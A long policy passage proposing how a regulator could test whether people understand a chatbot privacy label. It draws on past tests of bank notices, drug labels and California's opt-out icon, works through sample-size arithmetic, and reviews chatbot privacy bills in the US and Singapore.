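Many of the recommended questions require people to apply the label to an imaginary person, for example by deciding whether it allows a pregnant woman to take the drug. A guess at a yes-or-no question like this has a 50% chance of being right, so the interviewer should also ask for the reason. The FDA prefers questions that people answer in their own words, and warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option, since people may choose it just because it sounds sensible.

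These studies have no control group, so they can show that enough people understand a label but not that the label taught them, since some may already have known the answer. Comparing a new notice with an old one can show an improvement, but not that the result is good enough. A regulator could test for both by giving one group the new notice and another the old one or none, and setting a pass mark.

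### California's opt-out icon

Since January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let residents refuse the sale of their personal information. The state's draft rules required businesses to provide a link labeled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" or "Do Not Sell My Info", and left room for an optional button or logo. In *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles*, Habib, Zou and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed and tested one.

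The researchers drew 11 icons and tested them on 520 people, then tested 16 possible phrases on another 540. People often misunderstood icons without words. Of the 371 people who later saw an icon with a crossed-out dollar sign, 9% expected something to do with payment, even though some of them saw it beside a phrase. In the main experiment, 1,468 people each saw one of 23 combinations of icon and phrase on the page of an invented online shoe shop. A blue switch with a check mark on one side and an X on the other was the best icon for showing that a site offered privacy choices. When it appeared with the words "Privacy Options", 93% of people expected it to lead to choices about their data.

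After seeing the early results, the California attorney general's office proposed its own icon in February 2020. It was also a switch, but it was red, had only an X, and looked much like an iPhone's on/off switch. The researchers tested this version against their own with 421 people, showing the icons in both red and blue and always beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information".

Among those who saw the attorney general's design, 28.4% thought it was a working switch already set to "do not sell" and that clicking it would allow the website to sell their data. Only 7.3% thought this about the researchers' design. People who made this mistake would probably not click the icon and never use their right to refuse. The color made little difference to most answers, so the shape probably caused the mistake.

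The attorney general's office dropped its icon after the researchers shared these findings. In December 2020, it proposed rule changes that recommended the researchers' blue icon instead. The office had altered a tested design in ways that might have looked minor, which shows why a regulator needs to test the final version as well as the prototype.

The researchers, who had designed the winning icon, also reported its weaknesses. When they asked people to describe what would happen after a click, only 21% of those who saw their icon expected a page with choices about the sale of their data, compared with 12% for the attorney general's version. In the earlier experiment, when asked directly, as many as 40% thought that clicking the researchers' icon beside "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" would definitely or probably give the website permission to sell their data. Few people had raised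 this possibility themselves, so the question may have suggested it.

### Noticing a notice and using it later

In nearly all these tests, someone handed people the notice or pointed it out. The table compares what the pre-launch tests covered and what they left out.

| Notice | Main test | Standard | What changed | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank privacy notice | 1,032 people | Better than other styles | Agencies cut it to one sheet and moved the opt-out form to page one | Whether customers read it when nobody asks them to |
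| US mortgage forms | 858 people | Better than the old forms | CFPB revised and retested the part on closing costs | Whether borrowers use them well in ordinary conditions |
| EU medicine leaflets | At least 20 people per leaflet | 81% find and understand each fact | Companies revise the leaflet between rounds | Whether patients read them at home |
| US non-prescription drug labels | Sample size depends on the target | Lower confidence limit above a target | Companies revise the label and retest | Buying and taking the drug, which other studies cover |
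| California opt-out icon | 1,468 people, then 421 | Better than other icons | Attorney general dropped the first icon and recommended another | Whether visitors notice it while browsing |

The FDA has the most systematic approach, using separate studies to test whether people understand a drug label and how they act on it. It warns that comprehension results do not predict behavior. In a self-selection study, according to separate FDA guidance, people apply the label to their own medical history and decide whether the drug is suitable for them. An actual-use study then examines how people use the product without a doctor's supervision. The FDA recommends testing comprehension first, since there is little point in observing how people use a label they can't understand.

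Someone can know that a drug is unsafe during pregnancy and still forget to check whether it is safe with another medicine they take. A study that only asks about imaginary people would not reveal this. The bank and mortgage experiments also used invented banks and loans, so they show how well people can apply a notice to a prepared case, but provide less evidence of how well they would apply one to their own finances.

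California also had some evidence on whether people noticed the opt-out. Habib and colleagues report another study for the attorney general, in which researchers showed people a screenshot of a website and asked about a link near the opt-out. They then removed the screenshot and asked people to describe anything they had seen that would help them stop the sale of their data. Fewer than half accurately remembered the opt-out icon or phrase. Visitors who want to opt out would search more carefully, but those who do not know about the right to refuse have no reason to search.

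Testing a notice before launch also cannot show what companies will do with it. Some banks made errors when they filled in the model form, even though the agencies had tested its design on the public. In California, *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (2020) reports a manual check of the 500 most popular US websites, done soon after the state began enforcing its privacy law in July 2020. It studied how the websites had implemented the opt-out and how this affected people's awareness of it and their likelihood of using it. Habib and colleagues cite research showing that people struggled to find the required links, and that many opt-out processes used designs that steered people away from refusing. The shoe shop experiments could not have revealed this, because the researchers chose where the link appeared and had no reason to hide it.

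## A comprehension test for a chatbot privacy label

A regulator could test a chatbot label in five steps before requiring companies to show it. Each step is based on something researchers or regulators have already done, but the full sequence is a proposal, since none of the notices described above went through all five.

| Step | Precedent | New for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Several people independently fill in the label for the same chatbots | Researchers check whether two readers interpret a privacy policy in the same way | Rejecting a format if they disagree |
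| 2. Interviewers show the label to small groups, and designers redraft it | Medicine leaflets and US mortgage forms | Asking about exceptions that depend on what the user did |
| 3. A randomized experiment compares the label with other notices and with no notice | US bank notices and mortgage forms | A limit on mistakes that overstate protection |
| 4. People use a chatbot that carries the label, without instructions to read it | Actual-use studies of non-prescription drugs | Checking whether people's settings match what they want |
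| 5. The regulator tests again after launch | New tests when a drug label changes | A rule for deciding which changes matter |

The cheapest steps come first, so a poor design should fail before anyone pays for a large experiment.

### Step 1: Filling in the label independently

The regulator could ask three people to fill in the label for about ten chatbots, working separately from the chatbots' public documents. If, for the same chatbot, one person writes that staff may read chats and another writes that they may do so only with the user's agreement, companies would probably be just as inconsistent, and the format is not ready.

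Some disagreement about what a policy means is likely. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, several groups, including privacy experts and ordinary internet users, answered nine questions about the same policies. They agreed on some points about collecting and deleting data but often disagreed about sharing, even within the same group. In *Taking disagreements into consideration*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 115 privacy policies in which three people had labeled each passage. Some labelers thought that "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" described the company's own use of data, and others did not.

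Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Khatun and Bello used to compare app labels with policies, can measure how far the coders' agreement exceeds chance. Suppose two coders record whether each of ten chatbots trains on conversations by default. Each writes "yes" for eight chatbots, and their answers match for eight, which is 80% agreement. Two coders who each wrote "yes" 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% of the chatbots on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

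kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

A widely used scale describes scores from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two researchers checked shopping sites' privacy policies. Their agreement score was 0.71 on how long the sites kept data, and between 0.67 and 0.73 on all four of their questions. Their scores rose as they discussed their disagreements. Companies filling in a label would not have those discussions, so the regulator should measure agreement from the coders' first answers. It might reasonably require a score of 0.80 for every entry. Tao and colleagues reached 0.92 when they sorted changes to chatbot policies, but their task was easier because most changes were additions that came in groups.

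Kappa can be misleading when nearly every chatbot does the same thing, because a single disagreement then lowers the score sharply. Wang and colleagues consider it inadequate for such data and recommend reporting results for each category separately. The regulator should also look at the individual disagreements.

Coders can disagree because the label's definitions are unclear or because the company's documents are. To tell the two apart, the regulator could add a few invented chatbots with complete fact sheets. If the coders agree on the invented chatbots but not on the real ones, the label's definitions are probably clear and the companies need to publish more. A vague "may" in a policy would cause the second kind of disagreement, since King and colleagues read it as "does" but another coder could reasonably write "unclear".

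AI models could find some of the ambiguous entries before the coders start. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other on 93% of the texts that AI models classified the same way, but on only 60% of the texts they classified differently.

### Step 2: Interviews and redrafting

Interviewers would then test the draft label in rounds of about ten people, as companies do with medicine leaflets. Each person would look for a fact, explain it in their own words and apply it to an example. The designers would revise the label after each round and stop when a round revealed no new serious misunderstanding.

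The interviews would also test the questions for the later experiment. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), experts disagreed about the answers to 26% of the questions people asked about apps' policies, most often because they understood the question differently (11% of all the questions). For example, "who can contact me through the app" could be about the app's features or about how companies use personal data. "Can the company see your chats?" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to storage, software or staff, so "May an employee read this chat?" is clearer.

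The FDA advises companies testing drug labels to ask about one thing at a time and to avoid questions that give away the answer to a later one. It also prefers open questions to multiple-choice ones. The US standard for safety symbols dropped multiple-choice questions in 2022 as outdated, according to In Compliance's *On Your Mark*. Open questions take longer to mark, but the answers show why people misunderstand a label.

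A pilot can also reveal that participants aren't trying. Before comparing ways to present the policies of OpenAI and TikTok in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) ran two pilot sessions in person and three rounds online. A few people in the first online round finished in four minutes, although the study took 15 to 20 minutes in person. The researchers later shortened the quiz, set minimum times and warned participants that they would not be paid for careless answers.

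### Step 3: A randomized experiment

The regulator would randomly divide participants into four groups, which would see:

- the new label
- the chatbot's existing privacy policy
- a rival short format, such as the same facts in standard sentences
- no privacy information, only a description of the chatbot

Everyone would answer the same questions and could look back at any information they had received. The rival format is worth testing because short standard sentences did about as well as a grid in Kelley and colleagues' experiment. The group with no information shows how much people already knew. If 72% of people with the label answer the question about training correctly, but so do 70% of people given no information, people have learned almost nothing from the label.

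Méndez and Such's results show why the choice of questions and chatbots matters. They asked people to judge statements about a company's policy as true or false. For OpenAI's policy, people who had seen an interactive privacy label got about 67% right on average, and people who had seen the full text got about 61% right. Guessing would produce 50%. If people who do not know an answer guess at random, the share who know it is:

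share who know = 2 × share correct − 1

By this estimate, only about a third of the answers from people with the label reflected real knowledge, compared with just under a quarter of those from people with the full text.

The policy affected comprehension more than the format did. Across the study's five formats, people got about 60% of the statements about OpenAI right and 87% of those about TikTok. The statements had the same wording, but some were true for one company and false for the other. A label tested on only one chatbot could look better or worse than it is, so the regulator should use at least two invented chatbots with different rules.

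### Six sample questions

Fern is an invented chatbot. Its company trains on chats unless the user turns training off, but if the user rates an answer, the company may still train on that whole chat. With training off, the company removes deleted chats within 30 days, but it may keep rated chats for five years and chats flagged by its safety software for two years. Staff may read flagged chats whatever the user's settings. Only the free plan has ads, and the company does not use subscribers' chats for advertising.

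| Question | Correct answer | A wrong answer that overstates protection |
|---|---|---|
| Maya has never opened Fern's settings. May the company train on her chats? | Yes, because training is on unless she turns it off | "No, because she hasn't agreed" |
| You refused training, then clicked thumbs-down on an answer. May the company train on this chat? | Yes, on the whole chat | "No", or "Only on the answer I rated" |
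| Omar has refused training and never rates answers. On June 1, he deletes a chat that the safety software has not flagged. When should it be gone from the company's systems? | By July 1 | "On June 1" |
| Lena allowed training for a year, then refused it and deleted all her chats. Does the model lose what it learned from them? | No | "Yes" |
| You refused training, but the safety software flagged one of your chats. May an employee read it? | Yes | "No, only software can" |
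| Ana pays for a subscription. May the company use her chats to choose ads for her? | No | None, since "Yes" understates protection |

As the FDA recommends, each question would include the option "I don't know", and the question "Why?" would follow each answer.

Ana's question is meant to catch people who always assume the worst. They would get four of the six questions right without reading the label, and they would get full marks on a test where every correct answer was an unpleasant surprise. Omar's question also helps, because someone who thinks the company keeps everything forever would get it wrong.

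### Scoring the answers

Most comprehension tests count answers as right or wrong. A privacy test should also record the direction of the mistake, because people who overestimate their protection may reveal things they would otherwise keep private, and they cannot take back what a model has learned from their chats. People who underestimate their protection may lose out by avoiding a service that would have been safe for them, but they can discover the mistake later.

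Suppose 80% of people answer the thumbs-down question correctly with each of two labels. With the first, 16% wrongly think their refusal still protects the chat and 4% say they don't know. With the second, 4% wrongly think so and 16% say they don't know. A score that counts only correct answers would rate the labels equally, but the second is better because it leaves fewer people with a false belief.

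*Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* cites a draft US standard for safety symbols that recommended at least 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions", meaning dangerous misreadings. The draft warned that some messages were very unlikely to reach this level. A 5% limit may also be too strict for privacy labels. Even the better of the two California opt-out icons led 7.3% of people to think clicking it would allow the sale of their data. A regulator might start at 10% and lower the limit once companies have learned which wordings work. It should set the limit before the experiment, so that nobody can choose one the label happens to meet.

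The test should also ask people how sure they are of each answer, from 0 to 100%. The simplest comparison is:

overconfidence = average confidence − share correct

If people are 80% sure of their answers on average but only 55% of the answers are right, they are overconfident by 25 points. The regulator should also report how many people were confident but wrong in thinking the chatbot was more private than it is, because these people are the least likely to check.

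In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 US parents to review the privacy policy of a children's learning app and take a six-question quiz. Of those who saw the policy as plain text, 81.5% said they felt they understood it, but only 17.4% got at least five questions right. Méndez and Such's participants were much more accurate about TikTok than about OpenAI, but only 0.14 points more confident on a five-point scale.

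People can also learn from a label without feeling that they know more. *Models Matter* (2024) tested labels for differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data to hide individuals. People who saw the labels scored clearly higher on a comprehension test, but did not feel clearly more confident that they understood.

### How many people to test

Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly with the existing policy, and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 70% with the label. By convention, an experiment should have a 5% significance level, so that it would find a difference only one time in 20 if none existed, and 80% power, so that it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula correspond to these two choices:

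people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² = 353

Each group needs about 350 people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take almost 1,500 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Ma and colleagues had about 50 people in each of six groups. In the best group, which saw the policy followed by a slide summary, 41.7% got at least five questions right, compared with 17.4% in the plain-text group. Even this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

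A pass mark needs a different calculation. Suppose the target is 80% and the regulator applies the FDA's rule, so the lower confidence limit has to be above the target. If 85% of the sample answers correctly, the smallest sample that passes is:

people needed = 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² = 196

About 200 people are therefore enough for a label to pass if 85% of them answer correctly. But if 85% of the whole public would answer correctly, about half of all samples will score below 85% by chance, so a good label would fail a 200-person test about half the time. Giving the label an 80% chance of passing takes 400 to 470 people, depending on the approximation.

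The label also has to pass on every important fact. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each of six facts, and the results are independent, its chance of passing on all six is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Raising that chance to 80% would take 700 to 800 people, or fewer than 200 if 90% of the public understood each fact. Extra rounds of interviews in step 2 could therefore save a lot of money in step 3.

Passing on every fact still doesn't mean that most people understand the whole label. If 80% understand each of five facts, and knowing one does not make someone more likely to know another, the share who understand all five is:

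0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33, or 33%

In practice, careful readers tend to get several answers right, so the share would probably be higher, up to 80% if the same people understood everything. Ma and colleagues' quiz suggests that it may not be much higher. People who saw the plain policy got 52% of the answers right. If their answers had been independent and the questions equally hard, about 13% would have got at least five of the six right. The actual figure was 17.4%.

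For 80% of people to understand all five independent facts, about 96% would have to understand each one, which is probably unrealistic for a label. The regulator could instead set a pass mark for each fact and publish the share of people who got everything right. A shorter list of essential facts would also help.

### Step 4: A trial in a working chatbot

A label that passes the experiment has worked for people who had a reason to read it, so in the next trial the researchers would not mention privacy until the end, when they would explain the study's real purpose. Participants would sign up to try a chatbot on ordinary tasks, such as planning a week's meals or drafting a complaint. A random half would see the label during sign-up and in the menu, and the other half would not see it.

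Researchers have used this approach before. Ma and colleagues recruited parents to give feedback on the app without telling them beforehand that the study was about its privacy policy. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a similar study in which computer science students worked on tasks containing sensitive information in a simulated ChatGPT with a privacy panel beside the chat.

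At the end, participants would answer questions about their own session, such as "You clicked thumbs-up on the second answer. May the company train on this chat?" These questions would test whether people can apply the label to themselves, as the FDA's self-selection studies do for drugs. In one test described in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, 95% of people understood the dose of the heartburn drug omeprazole and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days. People often find it harder to apply a label to themselves than to answer questions about single facts like these. Deciding whether a drug suits them, for example, may require checking several conditions at once.

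Software could record whether people opened the label, but a label in plain view leaves no such trace, so the researchers would also have to ask whether people had noticed it. The answers need correcting. In an experiment on chatbot disclosures reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of people who had seen no AI label said they had seen one. Suppose 65% of people in the privacy trial say they saw the label, but so do 30% of those whose chatbot did not have one. If the same share of people in both groups would say yes without having noticed a label, then:

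share who really noticed = (65 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 50%

Acceptance of the terms is a poor measure of whether people understood them. In the three of Ma and colleagues' groups where everyone was free to consent, 96.9% of the parents who got at least five questions right consented, as did 97.3% of those who got fewer right. A better measure is whether people's settings match their wishes. Researchers running the test would ask participants whether they wanted the company to train on their chats, then check the setting. Leaving training on is a sound choice for someone who is happy to allow it, but not for someone who objects, whatever their quiz score.

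Few labels would reach 80% understanding in this trial, because many people would ignore them. A fairer standard would be that people with the label know more than people without it, are no more likely to overestimate their protection, and are more likely to have the settings they want. The researchers should also compare how much sensitive information the two groups type into the chatbot, in case the label makes people less careful.

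### Step 5: Testing again after launch

The regulator would repeat the experiment about a year after launch, with new participants and new questions. By then, some people would have seen the label many times, so the results would show whether familiarity helps. The questions would need to be new because people can score better on questions they have already seen. When Ma and colleagues let 113 parents who had scored too low review the policy and retake the same quiz, 66.4% improved, but the researchers could not tell how much of this came from seeing the questions before.

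The FDA may ask for a new comprehension study when a company proposes a substantive change to a drug label, such as a new warning. Requiring a new study for every change to a chatbot's privacy policy would be impractical. Tao and colleagues counted 13 versions of Anthropic's policy between February 2023 and May 2025, about one every nine or ten weeks.

The company could use the test questions to decide when to retest the label. After each change, it would answer them again for its own chatbot. If every correct answer stayed the same, the label would not need a new test. If Fern's company began keeping deleted chats for 60 days instead of 30, Omar's answer would change, but the label would need only a new number and perhaps a check with 10 or 20 people. A new kind of exception, such as training on chats that users share by link, would require new interviews and a new experiment.

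### People who need their own pass mark

A label can pass a test on its average result even if many people in one group don't understand it. Suppose 15% of a sample of 400 read poorly, and only half of them understand an entry, compared with 90% of the others. Overall, 84% understand it, which is just enough to pass an 80% mark under the FDA's rule.

Weak readers should therefore have to reach the pass mark as a separate group. Ma and colleagues' results suggest this would be difficult, though their groups were small. Only 11.8% of parents with a high-school education got at least five questions right on the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. Adding more to a label may not help. In *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines*, people with limited health literacy thought a drug label communicated its main message less well when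 it had a second icon.

The regulator would have to recruit extra weak readers, because a normal sample contains too few. With 60 of them, a label that 85% understood would have a lower confidence limit of about 76% and would fail only because the group was small. Interviewers could also read the questions aloud, so that they don't mistake trouble reading a question for misunderstanding the label.

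Teenagers need separate tests partly because the correct answers may differ for them. Microsoft's 2025 policy, for example, excluded the data of signed-in users under 18 from model training. The FDA recommends a reading test designed for adolescents, and a chatbot test could use the same one. Many teenagers would also need a parent's permission to take part, which would slow recruitment.

The regulator should not assume that older people will do worse, although they may be less familiar with settings menus. In Ma and colleagues' study, parents aged 51 to 64 did slightly better than those under 31, but each age group was small and the study provides no evidence about people in their seventies.

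Each translation also needs testing, since most problems with the early Spanish version of the US mortgage forms came from the translation. A full experiment in every language would be expensive, so for less common languages the regulator could interview 20 people, as the EU does for medicine leaflets. This would at least find serious errors.

### Who should run the test

Chatbot companies know their products best, but like designers who test their own labels, they have an interest in the result. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the questions' subjects, the pass marks and the rules for excluding participants before the experiment, and the anonymized answers afterwards. The exclusion rules matter because people who answer carelessly may be the ones who would also skim a label. Méndez and Such followed standard practice when they left out 143 of 597 people for careless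 or seemingly random answers.

The FDA divided the work in a useful way for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The agency planned for two outside research organizations to test a model label, according to an *OMB approval memo* from the White House budget office's reviews of federal surveys. Drug companies could then add their product's details to the label and would only have to test how consumers used the product.

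The regulator could pay an outside organization to carry out the first three steps once, using invented services. Companies would then fill in the tested format and run the trial in their own chatbot, under the regulator's rules. Small companies would benefit most, because they could use a good label without paying to develop one.

### Cost, delay and artificial settings

The main experiment would not be expensive by government standards. Suppose it needs 1,850 usable sets of answers, 800 from the label group and 350 from each of the other three groups. Méndez and Such recruited 600 people to get 454 usable sets, so at that rate the regulator would need to recruit about 2,450. If it paid each person £2.25 for 18 minutes, as they did, payments to participants would come to about £5,500, excluding staff, the recruitment website's fees, the coders and the interviews. Testing weak readers, teenagers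 and speakers of other languages would cost much more per person, since interviewers would have to meet many of them. The working trial would probably cost the most, unless companies ran it with their own users.

Delay is a stronger objection. The US mortgage forms took more than two years to go from the first interviews to the main experiment, and chatbots change quickly. But the test would use invented chatbots to evaluate a format, so the regulator would not have to start again if a company changed its terms halfway through. Companies could publish voluntary labels in the meantime, as Singapore encourages them to do. If an urgent problem came up, the regulator could require one plain warning after two rounds of interviews and test the full label later.

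The experiment is also artificial, because its participants are more attentive than ordinary users and have no existing trust in the brand. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a label will work in daily use. A failure is more informative, because a label that attentive people misunderstand is unlikely to do better with distracted ones. The working trial is more realistic, though its participants still know they are in a study.

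Companies might also write labels to suit the test, for example by explaining the thumbs-down rule in detail and neglecting everything else. The regulator could prepare several questions on every entry and choose among them at random for each experiment, so that companies would have to explain the whole label to do well.

Perhaps no label would pass. In the best-performing of Ma and colleagues' groups, fewer than half the parents got five of six questions right on the first attempt. If an entry still fails after careful redrafting, the practice it describes may be too complicated to explain in a short notice. Fern's company could then simplify the practice, for instance by no longer training on rated chats when the user has refused training.

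## Arguments over requiring a label

No country appears to require chatbot companies to show a privacy label, although lawmakers have proposed many other rules for chatbots. In its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. Twelve states have passed laws on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the disclosures in these laws mostly tell users that they are talking to an AI. The tracker has columns for limits on training and advertising but none for privacy labels or for tests of whether users understand a notice, so probably few bills include either.

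### Test first, then require

Writing about privacy notices in general, McDonald and colleagues asked supporters of new formats to test them rigorously before promoting them. US agencies did this for bank notices and mortgage forms. If a legally required notice contains a mistake, every company must repeat it to all its customers, and officials usually need new formal rule-making to correct it. California avoided such a mistake with its opt-out icon because researchers tested it first.

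Regulators could use testing as a reason never to require a label. Article 12 of the GDPR lets companies combine their privacy information with standardized icons that give an overview of how they will use people's data. It also lets the European Commission decide what the icons should show. More than eight years after the law took effect, the Commission has not adopted any.

Part of the reason is that the GDPR gives the Commission this power without a deadline. The European Parliament voted in 2014 for a table of six icons, including one for companies that did not sell personal data, but the final law left out the table. In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised doing extensive research into whether icons work before standardizing a set of them. Nobody had a duty to finish that research, and California's experience suggests that good icons are hard to design.

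A deadline would reduce this danger. The law behind the US mortgage forms gave the CFPB until July 2012 to propose them, and the bureau still had time for repeated tests. A chatbot law could also set a fallback, such as a few plain sentences that companies must show if no label has passed testing by the deadline. Companies that dislike labels would then gain little by prolonging the tests.

### Require now and revise

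Some evidence can be gathered only after a rule takes effect, since no experiment can show what people do after seeing a label for a year. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends making transparency compulsory to build up evidence about chatbots, then reviewing the law's impact. The recommendation covers transparency in general, but the same reasoning applies to a privacy label.

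The *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* is the bill in the US Congress that comes closest to requiring a label. Senators Mark Kelly and Jim Justice introduced it on July 23, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. Despite its name, most of its protections cover users of every age. Companies would have to disclose, in a form the FTC prescribes, whether and when people may review a conversation. If a user sought personal advice on a serious medical or financial decision, the chatbot would have to explain that no doctor-patient or similar privilege protects the conversation. Training would require the user's consent.

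The bill would require companies to make these disclosures easy to understand, but it would not require anyone to test whether people understand them. Its deadlines also leave little time for testing. Most of the companies' duties would begin 180 days after the bill became law, while the FTC would have a year to write the rules and publish example templates. Companies might therefore have to disclose human review for six months before they knew the prescribed form. A federal standards agency would have 18 months to write voluntary guidelines, which could cover users' understanding, so its advice might arrive after the FTC had settled the wording.

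Senator Edward Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would require companies to use plain language suited to the age of the children likely to use a chatbot. But the disclosure it requires is a reminder, at least every 30 minutes, that the user is talking to an AI. The Senate Commerce Committee had advanced the bill by early August, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group.

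However, regulators might not revise a label after requiring it. iPhone users misunderstood the terms on Apple's label in 2022 and still did in 2025. Apple isn't a regulator, but a regulator would face similar reluctance to change its label, because every company would have built its systems around the first version.

A law could answer this by setting a date for the review and specifying the evidence it must consider. A regulator could also have each company show the label to a random half of its users for the first few months. The other half would serve as a control group, so the regulator could measure the label's effect under real conditions. People would still be using an untested label during those months, which would do little harm if the label is useless but more if it falsely reassures them.

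### What a US government can make companies say

An untested label would also be easier to challenge in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people, including businesses, speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Several lower courts have accepted other purposes, such as informing consumers. Courts apply a stricter test to requirements outside this rule, and the government must usually show that the requirement directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

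Evidence about what people already know matters under this rule. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required unlicensed pregnancy centers to state that they were unlicensed. The court ruled that the state had to justify the notice, and pointed out that it had offered nothing to suggest that women did not already know the centers were unlicensed. A government defending a chatbot label could cite Malki and colleagues' UK survey on human review, though a survey of Americans would be more persuasive.

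Courts also look at whether a less intrusive notice would work. San Francisco wanted health warnings to fill 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks. A federal appeals court blocked the rule in 2019, partly because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would be enough. Testing a long chatbot label against a short one could help a government avoid this problem.

Two cases about cigarette warnings show how evidence can affect a court's decision. In 2012, a federal appeals court rejected the FDA's first set of graphic warnings because the agency had not shown that they would reduce smoking. The FDA then developed new warnings and tested whether they improved people's understanding of the risks. In 2024, a different appeals court found the new warnings factual and uncontroversial and rejected the tobacco companies' First Amendment claim, though the companies continued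 to challenge the rule on other grounds. The two courts also applied different legal tests, so better evidence was not the only reason for the different outcomes.

*Zauderer* allows the government to require a statement such as "We train on your chats unless you turn this off", provided it is true of the company that has to show it. A grade such as "D for privacy" is more vulnerable to challenge, because companies can dispute how the government weighed the criteria. A label's format can also make it inaccurate. If a label had room only for the longest storage period, a company could argue that the government was making it mislead customers whose chats it deletes after 30 days. Even a true statement could be open to challenge if tests showed that most people misread it, for example by taking "Staff may read your chats" to mean that staff read all of them.

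### Begin voluntarily and decide later

Singapore's government is the main supporter of this position. Its voluntary info card lets companies try out a format before any law fixes it, and a small country may find it easier to persuade global companies than to compel them. Free Malaysia Today reported that when Josephine Teo described the plan in May 2026, she also said Singapore was developing tests for AI products and accrediting organizations to evaluate them. Those organizations might also be able to check the cards.

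On September 8, 2026, Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would make basic disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses of AI, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data. In a written answer, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) called the guidelines a voluntary baseline. It said that, to address specific risks, the government would also consider how companies use the technology, what harm it might do and how well existing measures work. It gave no date for a decision.

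A voluntary scheme lets companies with the least attractive practices stay out or omit awkward facts. Neither Teo's remarks nor the ministry's answer explained how the government would judge whether the cards work. If officials only counted how many companies publish a card, they could declare success without knowing whether users had learned anything from it. A comprehension test is therefore as useful to Singapore as to a country planning a mandate.

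Singapore separately requires companies to tell people about AI training. Under guidelines issued on July 20, 2026, a company that relies on people's consent to train a large model on their data must tell them so specifically, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A general phrase such as "new product development" is not enough. The notice must enable people to understand which types of data the company will use, how it will train on them and what the model does. A company also cannot require people to agree to training in order to use its service, beyond what is reasonable to provide that service.

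This duty applies only when the company needs consent. The law has exceptions to the consent requirement, including one for improving a business, and a company that can rely on one does not have to send this notice. The regulator also lets companies put the notice in a privacy policy and spread it over several layers, so many people may never read it.

### Limit the practices

Other campaigners and researchers want governments to restrict what companies do with conversations, however clearly the companies explain it. In testimony to a US House committee in November 2025, Jennifer King said that Americans want limits on the data companies collect about them, especially health data. The main advantage of limits is that they protect even people who would never read a label.

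Three US advocacy groups, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, have turned this idea into model legislation. Their *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would ban companies from using chats to choose ads, and from training on the chats of anyone under 18 or of adults who have not agreed. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version, the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), on July 9. Foushee argued in *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026) that families deserve control over their personal data.

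The federal bill would require companies to ask for consent in a separate, plainly written request, and refusing could not take more steps than agreeing. Continuing to use the chatbot or accepting general terms would not count as consent. Companies could not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to replace their opt-outs with opt-ins, which would protect people who never open the settings.

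The storage limit would make less difference. The model bill allows companies to keep chats for ten years. The federal bill allows five, which is as long as Anthropic keeps training data now. ChatGPT users who want to keep their history might be worse off under the five-year limit, because the oldest saved chats will reach that age in November 2027.

Even with limits, companies would have some things to explain to users. The model bill does not count as training any change that reduces a risk of harm to users, so a company could use chats to make such changes to its model without consent. Users would need to know about this exception and understand the consent request. The federal bill would require the FTC to publish a template, but only for the bill's transparency notices, such as the one telling users that they are talking to an AI. Neither bill requires comprehension testing.

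Companies will probably object that they need conversations to improve their models and that ads pay for free access. They may also go to court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, because the law singled out particular speakers and messages. Winters and colleagues say they drafted their bill to withstand constitutional challenges, but no court has tested it.

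Some states are moving in this direction. In October, a New Jersey Assembly committee advanced a bill based on the model, A5607, according to EPIC. California has restricted advertising and the use of data in companion chatbots available to children, according to the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. The table compares the main proposals as of early December 2026. Neither federal bill for all users has become law, and both will lapse unless this Congress passes them before it ends in early January.

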